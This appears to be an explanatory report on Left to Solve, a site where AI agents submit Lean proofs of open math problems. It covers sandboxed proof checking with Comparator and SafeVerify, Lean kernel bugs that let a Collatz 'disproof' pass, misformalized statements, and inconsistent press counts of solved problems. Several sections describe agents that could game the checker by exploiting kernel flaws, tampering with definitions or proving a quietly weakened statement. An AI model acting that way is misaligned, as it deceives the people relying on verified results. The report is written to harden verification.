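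The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Most agents presumably do try to prove the theorem, but the person receiving a file can't tell from its source whether the attempt is honest, so it is safer to treat every such file as malicious. The manual recommends Comparator for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. Left to Solve is clearly a high-risk case, because it takes AI-written proofs from strangers, ranks the contributors and advertises million-dollar prizes.

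### Checking a stranger's proof

Compiling a Lean file runs code from that file, which could in theory delete everything on the computer. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, for an opinion on its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of generated code. As a precaution, Buzzard first put the files in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can change. The computer then ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no verdict was possible until the code compiled, and Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

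A hostile file can also do subtler damage, such as changing a definition so that a hard statement becomes trivial, or interfering with the program that checks the file. An agent whose goal is to get a proof accepted could do this by exploiting a flaw in the checker, and its owner may not know.

Comparator deals with this by separating the question from the answer. Somebody trustworthy writes a "challenge" file with the statement and a `sorry`, and the stranger sends a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, the check then works as follows:

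1. Comparator compiles both files in sandboxes and exports the results as plain data.
2. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
4. It runs the solution through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the stranger's code can't interfere. It can also run a second, independent kernel called nanoda.

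The order matters. If the organiser has already compiled the stranger's file outside the sandbox, that file may have altered the challenge.

Comparator can accept an answer that doesn't settle the question when the solver has to supply part of the statement. Suppose the challenge is to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the solver has to fill in "true" or "false". The solver could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires a further check of all such answers, possibly by a person. Many open problems are yes-or-no questions, and the OEIS conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote in Lean have this form.

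SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same job. Its developer adapted it from lean4checker and added a comparison with a trusted copy of the statement. Adamczewski (2026) used it for *OEIS OPEN*, a benchmark of those conjectures, with three separate containers without network access. The agent worked in the first container, a clean copy of Lean compiled the proof in the second, and SafeVerify ran in the third. Only the text of the proof left the agent's container, so nothing else the agent had changed there could affect the result. Adamczewski still had to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between the containers.

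Adamczewski also ran Comparator on all the submissions from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted solutions to two other conjectures, which SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, so the final count was 144. The two tools agreed in nearly every case, but a site that needs an exact count should name the tool it used. Epoch AI already requires Comparator for its benchmark of Erdős problems.

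### When the kernel was wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file had no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

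skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what went wrong. Lean users can define their own types of data, including types that contain themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts these nested types into a simpler form. If a type had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared in the conversion before the kernel had checked it. A nonsensical expression could get through in this way and lead to a proof of False, the statement in Lean that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could prove any theorem.

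An ordinary proof couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean normally catches the bad expression earlier, during elaboration. The file needed special code to send its definitions straight to the kernel. The bug was in the program, and the logic that the program implements was sound.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could get a false proof past even Comparator. The bug wasn't in nanoda, but a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's file because of a separate bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had come across the report of the nanoda bug.

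Patrick Hulin had found another such bug that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026).

| Fixed | Problem | Effect on other tools |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Code running in the same process could trick the kernel | Comparator was safe |
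| 28 July | Unchecked parameters in nested types | Comparator and lean4lean, another independent kernel, were affected; nanoda was not |
| By 14 September | The kernel's answer could depend on what it had compared earlier | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| By 14 September | An incomplete test for whether an expression was a statement | nanoda accepted the bad proof; lean4lean probably would not |
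| By 14 September | A memory counter overflowed | Kernels that don't use Lean's own runtime were safe |

The table shows why it helps to check a proof with several kernels. lean4lean shared one of the flaws and nanoda shared another, but for each flaw at least one other tool was safe or probably safe. This protection has limits, since Kumar's file shows that one proof can exploit different bugs in different kernels. The people running the checks also have to keep every kernel up to date.

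The September release added further safety checks to the kernel. The July bug is now a public test for independent checkers, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

These bugs change very little for honest proofs, because each exploit needed a deliberately constructed file. But AI models can now help find flaws in the kernel, and the Collatz file was the kind of submission Left to Solve asks for, a Lean file that appears to settle a famous open problem. If the site had been running in July, even Comparator using only the official kernel would not have stopped that file.

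### Which checks Left to Solve runs

Left to Solve doesn't document its checks on its home page. According to the launch-day page, every proof is "compiled by the Lean checker, in public", which could mean anything from ordinary compilation to Comparator. Its description of the process doesn't mention an axiom check, a comparison with a trusted statement or a version of Lean. Press reports don't clarify this either. Kommersant, for instance, reported only that Lean had verified the solutions. The site links to its code on GitHub, where someone who knows Lean could look for the details.

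The site probably checks proofs for `sorry` placeholders and unusual axioms. If it accepted files containing either, an agent could have "proved" P ≠ NP in one line, but the launch-day snapshot showed hundreds of submitted proofs and no solved open problems. Agents may not have tried subtler tricks, so these results don't show whether the site would catch them.

The version of Lean also matters. All five kernel bugs were fixed more than ten weeks before Left to Solve opened, but Lean projects often stay on an older version because an update can break their files. A site using a Lean release from early July would still have the bugs.

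None of this matters much for A167481, because anyone can confirm the theorem on paper, but it matters more for a long proof that nobody has read. Since the proofs are public, an outsider could settle most doubts by running Comparator, with up-to-date versions of both kernels, on every accepted file. That would be fairly easy for problems from Formal Conjectures, whose reviewed statements can serve as the challenge files. For problems that had no Lean statement at launch, somebody has to write the challenge file first. If the agent that wrote the proof also wrote the statement, there is no independent version for Comparator to compare it with.

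## Whether the Lean statement says what the mathematician meant

Comparator checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement, but that copy can itself be wrong. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a Lean version with the same mistake as Buzzard's:

```lean
import Mathlib

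def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement. Lean compiles this code, but the statement is false. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. An agent could refute the statement in one line:

```lean
theorem refutation : ¬ FermatStatement :=
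  fun h => h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

The line supplies the four numbers and leaves the arithmetic to `norm_num`, an automatic tactic. A correct version must require a and b to be positive. Excluding only the case where all three numbers are 0 would still allow 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

The Lean code is a misformalization because it omits one condition. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the intended theorem, but the version without that condition is a beginner's exercise.

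Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement in any AI-written proof matches the theorem in the paper. When the statement is this short, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell by reading it.

### Why errors collect among the solved problems

A misformalization can also make a problem easy to prove. An earlier version of Erdős Problem 728 was about whether, for any positive numbers ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n that meet three conditions:

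- a and b are both larger than εn.
- a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the numbers from 1 to a.
- a + b is larger than n + C log n.

If a = b = n, the first condition holds for ε less than 1, the second requires only that n! · n! divide itself, and the third holds when n is large. Similar choices work for larger ε. The prose version of the problem had left out an upper limit on a + b. *Formal Conjectures* now also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, which rules out this choice for large n, and it covers only small ε.

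Agents solve broken statements like this first, so errors are more common among solved problems than on the list as a whole. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 statements on a list are wrong in a way that makes them easy. If agents solve 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950, half of the solved statements are wrong, compared with 5% of the list. These numbers are invented, but Google DeepMind has seen the same effect. Its prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. A quick solution to an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

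An audit of 100 statements from the first release of Formal Conjectures found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven stated slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. An agent may be able to settle an unprovable statement by disproving it, as with the Fermat example, so up to seven of the 14 (the four unprovable statements and the three weaker ones) could have produced a false success on a site that accepts disproofs.

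The audit gives only a rough idea of the error rate for open problems. None of the 100 statements was labelled open, half were tests or other supporting statements, and the auditors treat 14 as a minimum.

### Where the errors come from

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 misformalizations, about one for every 26 statements now in the collection. They sort these errors into three levels. In a translation error, the prose is accurate and explicit but the code doesn't match it. In an underspecified problem, the prose is accurate but leaves something out, usually because specialists take it for granted. In a source error, the prose is wrong.

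| Level | Type of error | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean reads the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 (3%) | Erdős Problem 1054 |
| Translation | Semantic: Lean's numbers or operations behave unexpectedly | 103 (35%) | Polynomials with odd coefficients |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: the code changes or omits part of the problem | 140 (48%) | Erdős Problem 944 |
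| Underspecified | Implicit convention: the prose omits a condition that experts assume | 23 (8%) | Problem 58 on Green's list |
| Source | Reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) | Erdős Problem 918 |
| Source | Mathematical: the original contains a real mistake | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős Problem 728 |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 (87%), so in most cases the prose was clear and the person or AI system writing the Lean code translated it incorrectly.

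Erdős Problem 1054 is partly about whether a ratio f(n)/n can become as large as you like. A misplaced bracket turned this into the question of whether the ratio is infinite for infinitely many n. It never is, because f(n) is a whole number.

The semantic example is a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. Arithmetic can cause similar trouble. With fractions, 1/2 · 2 equals 1, but with natural numbers Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, so the answer is 0.

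Erdős Problem 944 is about whether certain graphs exist for every k ≥ 4, where k is the number of colours the graph needs. The Lean statement fixed the graph's points before k, which makes the task impossible if, for example, there is only one point.

Problem 58 on Green's list is about two sets, A and B, of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of A plus some member of B must be composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers). Green implicitly meant this for large N, but the Lean statement included N = 1, where A and B can both be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

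Erdős Problem 918 is about a huge infinite graph in which certain smaller parts should need at most countably many colours. One of Erdős's two papers on it left out "at most". If that version allows lines to be removed from a part, removing all of them leaves a part that needs only one colour, so no graph can meet the condition.

### Erdős Problems 978 and 124

Writing a problem in Lean can expose gaps in the original. Erdős Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and doesn't factor into simpler ones. The question was whether infinitely many n make f(n) "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it.

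After several attempts to write this in Lean, the question gained extra conditions. It now requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f. The last condition excludes polynomials such as

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5, so the question is whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is not divisible by the cube of any prime. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 8, the cube of 2, so f(n) is too. Without the extra condition, an agent could have answered "no" with this one example without learning anything about the question Erdős had in mind.

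The Formal Conjectures version of Erdős Problem 124 at first had the opposite fault, an unintended extra hypothesis. Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle to prove that version. An extra hypothesis normally makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then covers fewer cases. But Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis, so it also worked for the intended statement. Anyone can check this by deleting the hypothesis and compiling the file again. If the proof had needed the hypothesis, Lean would still have accepted the file, but the intended problem would have remained open.

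### Long definitions and short ones

Some statements are much harder to check than these because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions they need. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture for Formal Conjectures depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A reader has to understand the relevant definitions in that code to know what the statement means, and a mistake in any of them could change that meaning.

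Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the theorem's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

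Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. The proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove. A proof is also much weaker evidence for the statement of an open problem. Nobody knows whether the correct statement is true, so a proof may exist only because the Lean statement is wrong.

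OEIS conjectures are usually safer to translate into Lean. Most are about whole numbers and need only a short definition. The encyclopedia also lists the first terms of each sequence, so anyone can compare them with the terms the Lean definition produces. About four in five of the OEIS statements in Formal Conjectures are tests and other supporting statements, compared with one in five for the Erdős problems. One of the "quickest wins" on Left to Solve at launch, labelled "a 1" for sequence A368630, looks like one of these tests.

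These tests check the sequence but not the conjecture about it. Mathar's conjecture about A167481 was that

n·a(n) = 2(n − 1)·a(n − 1) + 4(2n − 1)·a(n − 2).

The recurrence makes sense only from n = 2, because it uses a(n − 2) and the sequence starts at a(0). If somebody stated it in Lean for every natural number n, the case n = 1 would be false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so a(n − 2) would become a(0), which is 1. The left side would then be 1 · a(1) = 0 and the right side would be 4. An agent could "disprove" a true conjecture this way, even though every listed term of the sequence was correct.

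### Lean code for a different theorem

Sometimes the Lean statement is correct but expresses a different result from the one the mathematician meant. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October that came with Lean code, Buzzard found that about 38, or 13%, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, rather than the conjecture itself.

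OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard had the impression that the company published before some of the Lean work was complete. Still, a reader who assumed that a paper "with a Lean proof" had its main theorem proved in Lean would have been wrong about roughly one paper in eight.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the checks had still not been done, though Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

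A Lean proof can also differ from its accompanying written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to its written proof. An AI system can change the meaning of an argument when it has to produce code that compiles. The theorem is still proved, because OpenAI used the Lean statement already in Formal Conjectures, but Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written argument is correct. The same caution applies to the papers that Left to Solve publishes for human readers.

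Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This limit applies to fully general methods, and a specialist can still check whether a particular ten-line statement is right.

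### Who writes the statements on Left to Solve

Somebody has to write Lean statements for the 55,471 open problems that had none at launch. The launch-day home page doesn't explain who writes them, whether one agent may write both the statement and the proof, or who reviews their work. The site has a page on how its papers are "checked, reviewed and corrected", but that description doesn't mention Lean statements.

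Agents very probably write most of the new statements, because there are too many for people to write. 林 counted 25,004 problems with an accepted proof on 8 December, but only 3,925 entries had a Lean statement at launch. At least 21,079 of the proved problems must therefore have been given a statement, or added to the list, within twelve days. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take specialists about 3,500 hours, which is about 37 people working full days for all twelve days.

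Letting one agent write both the Lean statement and its proof would be risky. If the agent can't prove a faithful translation of the problem, it may try a slightly different one and succeed. It may do this without meaning to cheat, because the new version can look just as reasonable. The agent's owner often won't know enough mathematics to notice the change.

The site does seem to check some statements added since launch. 林 counts 3,093 of the proved problems as open problems with strictly checked statements, but only 1,939 open problems had Lean statements at launch. 林 doesn't describe how the strict check works, and writes that Lean verifies the proofs without human review, so AI models may be checking the statements.

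Nobody seems to have published a count of the accepted proofs labelled "wrong question". DeMillo's "many" on Number 10 could mean a few dozen or several thousand. A proof of the wrong statement looks like a success until somebody, or some program, looks at the statement again after the checker has accepted the proof. The label is encouraging because it means that this second look is happening.

### How to catch a wrong statement

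The most reliable method is for a person to review the statement before anyone tries to prove it, as Formal Conjectures already requires. AI tools now help write most of its new submissions and increasingly help with the reviews, but haven't replaced the human reviewers. The 291 corrections show that errors still get through.

Two smaller projects also handle the statement separately from its proof. Lean's public benchmark for AI systems accepts new problems only after careful review, and Comparator then checks the solutions automatically. Problems should preferably need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib, which keeps the reviews manageable. On Prove2Me, another site where people bring their own agents, a named "captain" proposes each project and divides a result from a paper or textbook into small Lean statements for the agents to prove, so it's clear whom to ask if a statement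 is wrong. But Prove2Me has only 128 projects, and Left to Solve couldn't easily find a captain for each of its roughly 60,000 problems.

Test lemmas, simple facts that should hold if a definition is right, take less work. A single one would have exposed the error in the definition of polynomials with odd coefficients. The polynomial x + 1 should qualify, but under the faulty definition it doesn't, because its coefficient of x² is 0. Left to Solve could require a few test lemmas with every new definition, ideally from a different agent than the one that wrote the definition.

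An agent can catch a different kind of mistake by spending a few minutes looking for a counterexample to each new statement, starting with 0, 1, empty sets and other extreme cases. This would have caught the faulty versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and Green's problem, but not the extra hypothesis in Erdős Problem 124, because a statement that is too weak can still be true. To find such errors, someone has to compare the code with the prose.

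Language models can do part of that comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that searches a collection of Lean code for each theorem and definition in a paper. An ordinary search program first selects the 20 most promising pieces of code. A language model then decides whether any of them is equivalent to the item in the paper or partially matches it. A separate program checks for `sorry` placeholders. LeanTrail doesn't give the model that result, so the model can't treat a finished proof as evidence that the statement is faithful.

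One mismatch in their examples is easy to overlook because the only visible difference is the order of the symbols. A theorem in the paper gives a single constant c that works for every set A and every number N. The Lean version introduces c after A and N, so c may depend on them, which makes the claim weaker.

Venturim and colleagues compared LeanTrail with human judgments on 98 items from three projects. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model, it gave 91.8% of items the right status, and with GPT-6 Sol 92.5%. The two models made very different mistakes:

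| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the right status | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Items reported as more complete than they were | 4.4% | 0% |
| "Fully formalized" reports that were wrong | 17.9% | 0% |
| Fully formalized items that it recognised | 85.7% | 52.4% |

For Left to Solve, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes would be much less harmful. It rejected many good matches over unimportant differences, such as a rounded number, but never approved a bad one. A site could let a strict model like this approve the clear matches and have people check the rest. The evidence is thin, though, because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized and 63 had no counterpart in Lean. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every item that LeanTrail reports as formalized.

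If reviewers on Left to Solve have limited time, they should probably start with the open problems that agents have already solved, especially those with very short proofs. These problems are far fewer than the full 60,000 and are the most likely to have wrong statements.

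## How many problems were solved, by which count

Between 26 November and 8 December 2026, published counts of problems solved on Left to Solve ranged from 0 to 25,004. The site grew quickly, but much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Kommersant reported nearly 2,000 "problems", a term that could include known results. Two days later, Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* described agents solving open problems.

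| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | 0 | Open problems solved | Left to Solve |
| 26 November | 368 | Accepted proofs, mostly of known results | Left to Solve |
| First day as a whole | 42 | Open problems solved | 新智元 |
| Second day | 860, then 909, then 1,557 | Open problems solved | 新智元 |
| 29 November, 08:20 UTC | Over 2,400 | Open problems solved | 新智元 |
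| 29 November, 13:17 UTC | Nearly 2,000 | Problems with solutions verified in Lean | Kommersant |
| 1 December | 2,616 | Problems that the site reported as solved | IBTimes UK |
| 1 December | More than 2,600 | Open problems solved | Tom's Guide |
| 8 December | 25,004 | Entries with an accepted proof | 林 |
| 8 December | 3,093 | Open problems solved, with strictly checked statements | 林 |

The figures from 0 to 2,616, except the 368 proofs, probably all come from one counter. On launch day, the home page showed it at 0, labelled "open problems solved here so far". The figure of 42 for the same day is consistent with this, because 0 was the count at one moment and agents kept working afterwards.

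新智元 is the only source for the figures between 42 and 2,400, and some of the other numbers in its report can't be right. It reported nearly 9,000 proofs in 48 hours as an average of more than 6,000 a day, but the average would be about 4,500. It also wrote that 608 agents had taken 8,482 problems and submitted 241 proofs, of which 1,126 had passed. The launch-day home page has a sentence in the same form about activity since midnight, so these figures probably cover part of one day, and the number of submitted proofs is probably missing a digit. If so, the 608 are probably people, because that sentence gives the number of agents' owners.

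### What goes into each count

Suppose the checker accepts the following six files in one hour. The examples come from earlier in this report. Green's Problem 58 appears in its faulty version, which an agent can disprove by taking N = 1.

| File | Accepted proofs | Entries with a proof | Open problems solved, before review | Open problems solved, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the A167481 conjecture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
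| Another agent's proof of the same conjecture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof of Erdős Problem 999, a known result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof that a hard problem follows from two lemmas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof of one of those lemmas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disproof of the faulty version of Green's Problem 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four totals are correct, and a journalist could describe any of them as the number of "problems solved". The number of submitted proofs would be higher still, because it includes files Lean rejects.

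Duplicates like the one in the table seem to happen. On 29 November, according to 新智元, 334 agents were working on 302 problems, so some problems had more than one agent. Left to Solve may not count a second proof of the same problem, but when a problem has two proofs, counting files gives a different total from counting problems.

The 368 proofs on launch day probably included parts of split problems. Most of the proofs were of known results and none solved an open problem, so the rest did neither. Agents had split 46 hard problems by then, and each split should need a proof that the smaller statements imply the original problem. Some of the remaining proofs may also have been of simple test statements about a definition.

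The home page gave the number of accepted proofs as 357 in one place and 368 in another, because the first figure covered only proofs accepted since midnight UTC and the second covered all proofs so far. The other eleven were accepted before midnight, and perhaps came from people testing the site before its public launch.

### Where "nearly 2,000" came from

Kommersant probably took the figure from the site's counter of solved problems, although 新智元 had published a figure of over 2,400 about five hours earlier. The counter must have passed 2,000 at some point after it reached 1,557, so Kommersant may have used a reading, or somebody else's report, that was several hours old. The counter could also have fallen for a while if the site withdrew some solutions, though nobody reported this.

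Another possibility is a mix-up with the 1,939 open problems that had a Lean statement at launch. This number appeared in the site's description for search engines and in the message that the site suggested people post on X. A hurried reader could easily take "1,939 already stated in Lean" to mean that Lean had checked 1,939 solutions. The home page also listed 1,986 known results that still lacked a Lean proof, which is even closer to 2,000.

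In a later report, 林 compared the 3,093 open problems solved by 8 December with the number of problems that had a Lean statement at launch, and took the increase as a sign of astonishing speed. The difference between these figures doesn't measure progress, because the launch figure counts problem statements rather than solutions. 林 also gave the launch figure as 1,952, while the home page had 1,939, perhaps because the site added 13 statements soon after opening.

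Kommersant probably did use the solved counter, though, because it added that most of the solved problems came from the OEIS. That description wouldn't fit the 1,939 open problems with Lean statements. If those came from *Formal Conjectures*, about half were Erdős problems and only a small share were from the OEIS. Whoever supplied the OEIS detail must have seen which problems agents had solved.

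Kommersant's "nearly 2,000" was most likely a real count that was a few hours out of date, but it may have included problems that were not open or whose statements were not faithful. The newspaper also listed the Riemann hypothesis among the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems nine days after its proof was announced, so it doesn't seem to have done much to check which problems were still open. As one example, it said the site had confirmed "particular" conjectures from Erdős problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1940s, which could mean special cases rather than whole problems.

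### Why 2,400 solved problems would need new Lean statements

An agent can't earn an accepted proof for a problem without a Lean statement, and only 1,939 open problems had one at launch. If agents had solved 2,400 open problems by 29 November, at least

2,400 − 1,939 = 461

of them would have needed statements that somebody wrote after the launch. The same calculation gives 677 for the figure of 2,616 and 1,154 for the figure of 3,093.

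These are minimums, and the real numbers must be much higher, because the minimums would be exact only if agents had solved all 1,939 problems, including P ≠ NP. A more realistic guess is that agents solved at most three in ten, roughly the best model's share of OEIS conjectures in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*. That would be about 580 problems, so more than 1,800 of the 2,400 would have needed new statements. Even that guess is probably too high, because the site's original open statements include many famous problems.

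The counter could have reached 2,400 with fewer new statements if it had included known results. At launch, Left to Solve had 3,925 entries with Lean statements, covering both open problems and known results. To reach 2,400 without any new statements, agents would have had to prove 61% of these entries in three days. On launch day the site had 368 accepted proofs, equal to 9% of the entries, and some of those proofs may have been for parts of split problems.

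Kommersant's remark about the OEIS also suggests that new Lean statements were added after launch. If most of the nearly 2,000 solved problems came from the OEIS, agents had solved about 1,000 or more of its problems. *Formal Conjectures* has 190 open OEIS statements, and Left to Solve had 297 more open statements than that collection. Even if all 297 came from the OEIS, the site would have had fewer than 500 open OEIS problems in Lean at launch.

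Agents most likely started writing Lean statements for the conjectures that the site had listed only in prose, which would explain why the counter went from 42 to 860 within about a day. If so, the press figures depend heavily on statements written in those few days, many of which could have had little or no review before Kommersant and the other outlets published their counts.

### Why the list of open problems shrank

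While the number of solved problems rose, the number of open problems on the home page fell much faster.

| Date | Open problems listed | Fall since the previous figure | Latest reported number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | 57,410 | | 0 |
| 29 November | 50,913 | 6,497 | Over 2,400 |
| 2 December | 45,232 | 5,681 | 2,616 |

The figure for 29 November comes from 新智元, and the figure for 2 December from Number 10. Over the whole period, the number of open problems on the list fell by 12,178, but reported solutions account for only 2,616 of these, or 21%. After 29 November, it fell by 5,681, while the number solved rose by only about 200.

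The whole catalogue grew from 59,396 entries at launch to 62,712 on 8 December, so Baud can't have deleted thousands of duplicates unless other entries replaced them. Most of the missing open problems therefore probably stayed on the site and moved to another category.

A likely explanation is that an entry leaves the open list as soon as Lean accepts a proof, but joins the solved count only after its statement is checked. Richard DeMillo wrote on Number 10 on 2 December that thousands of accepted proofs still needed further judgment. If the explanation is right, thousands of entries would have been in neither count.

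The other published figures fit this explanation fairly well. Agents had sent nearly 9,000 proofs by 29 November. If the checker accepted 69% of them, as it did on launch day, it would have accepted about 6,200, which is close to the 6,497 drop in the open list. The two numbers shouldn't match exactly, because some proofs were of known results that had never been on the open list. The downward trend from 57,410 to 50,913 and 45,232 also continued, with 37,708 entries still without an accepted proof by 8 December.

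The more than 37,000 remaining problems are the entries without an accepted proof. 林 described them as untouched, but agents must have tried some of them and failed.

Baud may also have moved some problems after learning that they already had answers. The list of prizes shows that the catalogue changed for reasons other than new solutions:

| | 26 November | 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| Million-dollar Clay prizes | 4 | 5 |
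| Erdős prizes | 65 | 49 |
| Total Erdős prize money | $31,070 | $26,745 |

A new solution can't increase the number of unsolved prize problems, so somebody must have changed the status of a Clay problem or corrected the list. The 16 missing Erdős prizes totalled $4,325. If agents had solved 16 prize problems in three days, 新智元 would probably have led with that, but its main examples were the A167481 conjecture and Erdős Problem 999, which was a known result. The missing prize problems may have had older solutions, or agents may have proved faulty versions of them.

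### What the 25,004 proved entries include

The newest total, 25,004, is more than nine times the 2,616 that IBTimes UK had reported a week earlier. Most of the difference comes from a change in what the figure counts. The figure comparable to 2,616 is probably the 3,093 open problems with strictly checked statements, which is only 18% higher.

If the 2,616 and the 3,093 come from the same counter, its growth slowed from more than 2,400 in the first three days to 477 in the week after 1 December, even though agents were still producing thousands of accepted proofs. The agents may have run out of easy problems with good statements, the checks on statements may have become stricter, or the people or programs doing the checks may not have kept up.

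Only 12% of the proved entries, about one in eight, are in the group of 3,093. That leaves 21,911 others. Known results can't account for most of these, because the site had only 1,986 of them at launch. Suppose agents proved every one of those, and also proved all 3,316 entries by which the catalogue has grown. Then

21,911 − 1,986 − 3,316 = 16,609

entries would still be left over. If Baud didn't remove any entries, these were all on the open list at launch and now have an accepted proof, but are not among the open problems with strictly checked statements.

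Some of the 16,609 may be correct solutions whose statements nobody has checked yet. Others may have known answers, or proofs of the wrong statement. Nobody has published figures for each group, but someone could calculate them from the site's record of proofs, which lists each result's type.

It would be wrong to add the 21,911 to the number of open problems solved, although a reader might do so after seeing that agents had "solved" 40% of the site. They shouldn't all be treated as failures either, because nobody has yet run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written Lean code.

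The 3,093 is the best available figure, but it may still be too high, because a strict check of a problem's statement doesn't show whether somebody has already solved it. According to *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, AI systems had settled 160 of the 492 OEIS conjectures in Adamczewski's benchmark before Left to Solve opened. The accepted Lean proofs are public and easy to search, so if the site still listed those conjectures as open, an agent could have found a proof online and submitted it. Excluding such cases would lower the count by at most 160, or about 5%. Older answers in journals and books could lower it further.

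It is also unclear how strict the check is, especially if AI models are doing it. No outlet seems to have corrected its count, so the earlier figures are still online with no explanation of how they relate to the 3,093.

### Baud's tally by AI model

Baud's early tally broke down 757 solved problems by four families of AI models, with Claude far ahead. Claude's lead partly reflected how many people used each model. According to 新智元, nearly all of the top ten contributors used Claude Code.

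On the launch-day leaderboard, Genbox, who used Claude Opus 5.5, had 85 accepted proofs, or 23% of all the proofs on the site. One enthusiastic user could therefore change a model's total considerably.

The order also changes if the number of accepted proofs is divided by the number of problems taken:

| Contributor | Model | Accepted proofs per 100 problems taken |
|---|---|---|
| Genbox | Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 |
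| Deldor14 | GPT-6 | 69 |
| TheWaler | Gemini 4 Neon | 65 |
| mattdorman | Gemini 4 Carbon | 63 |

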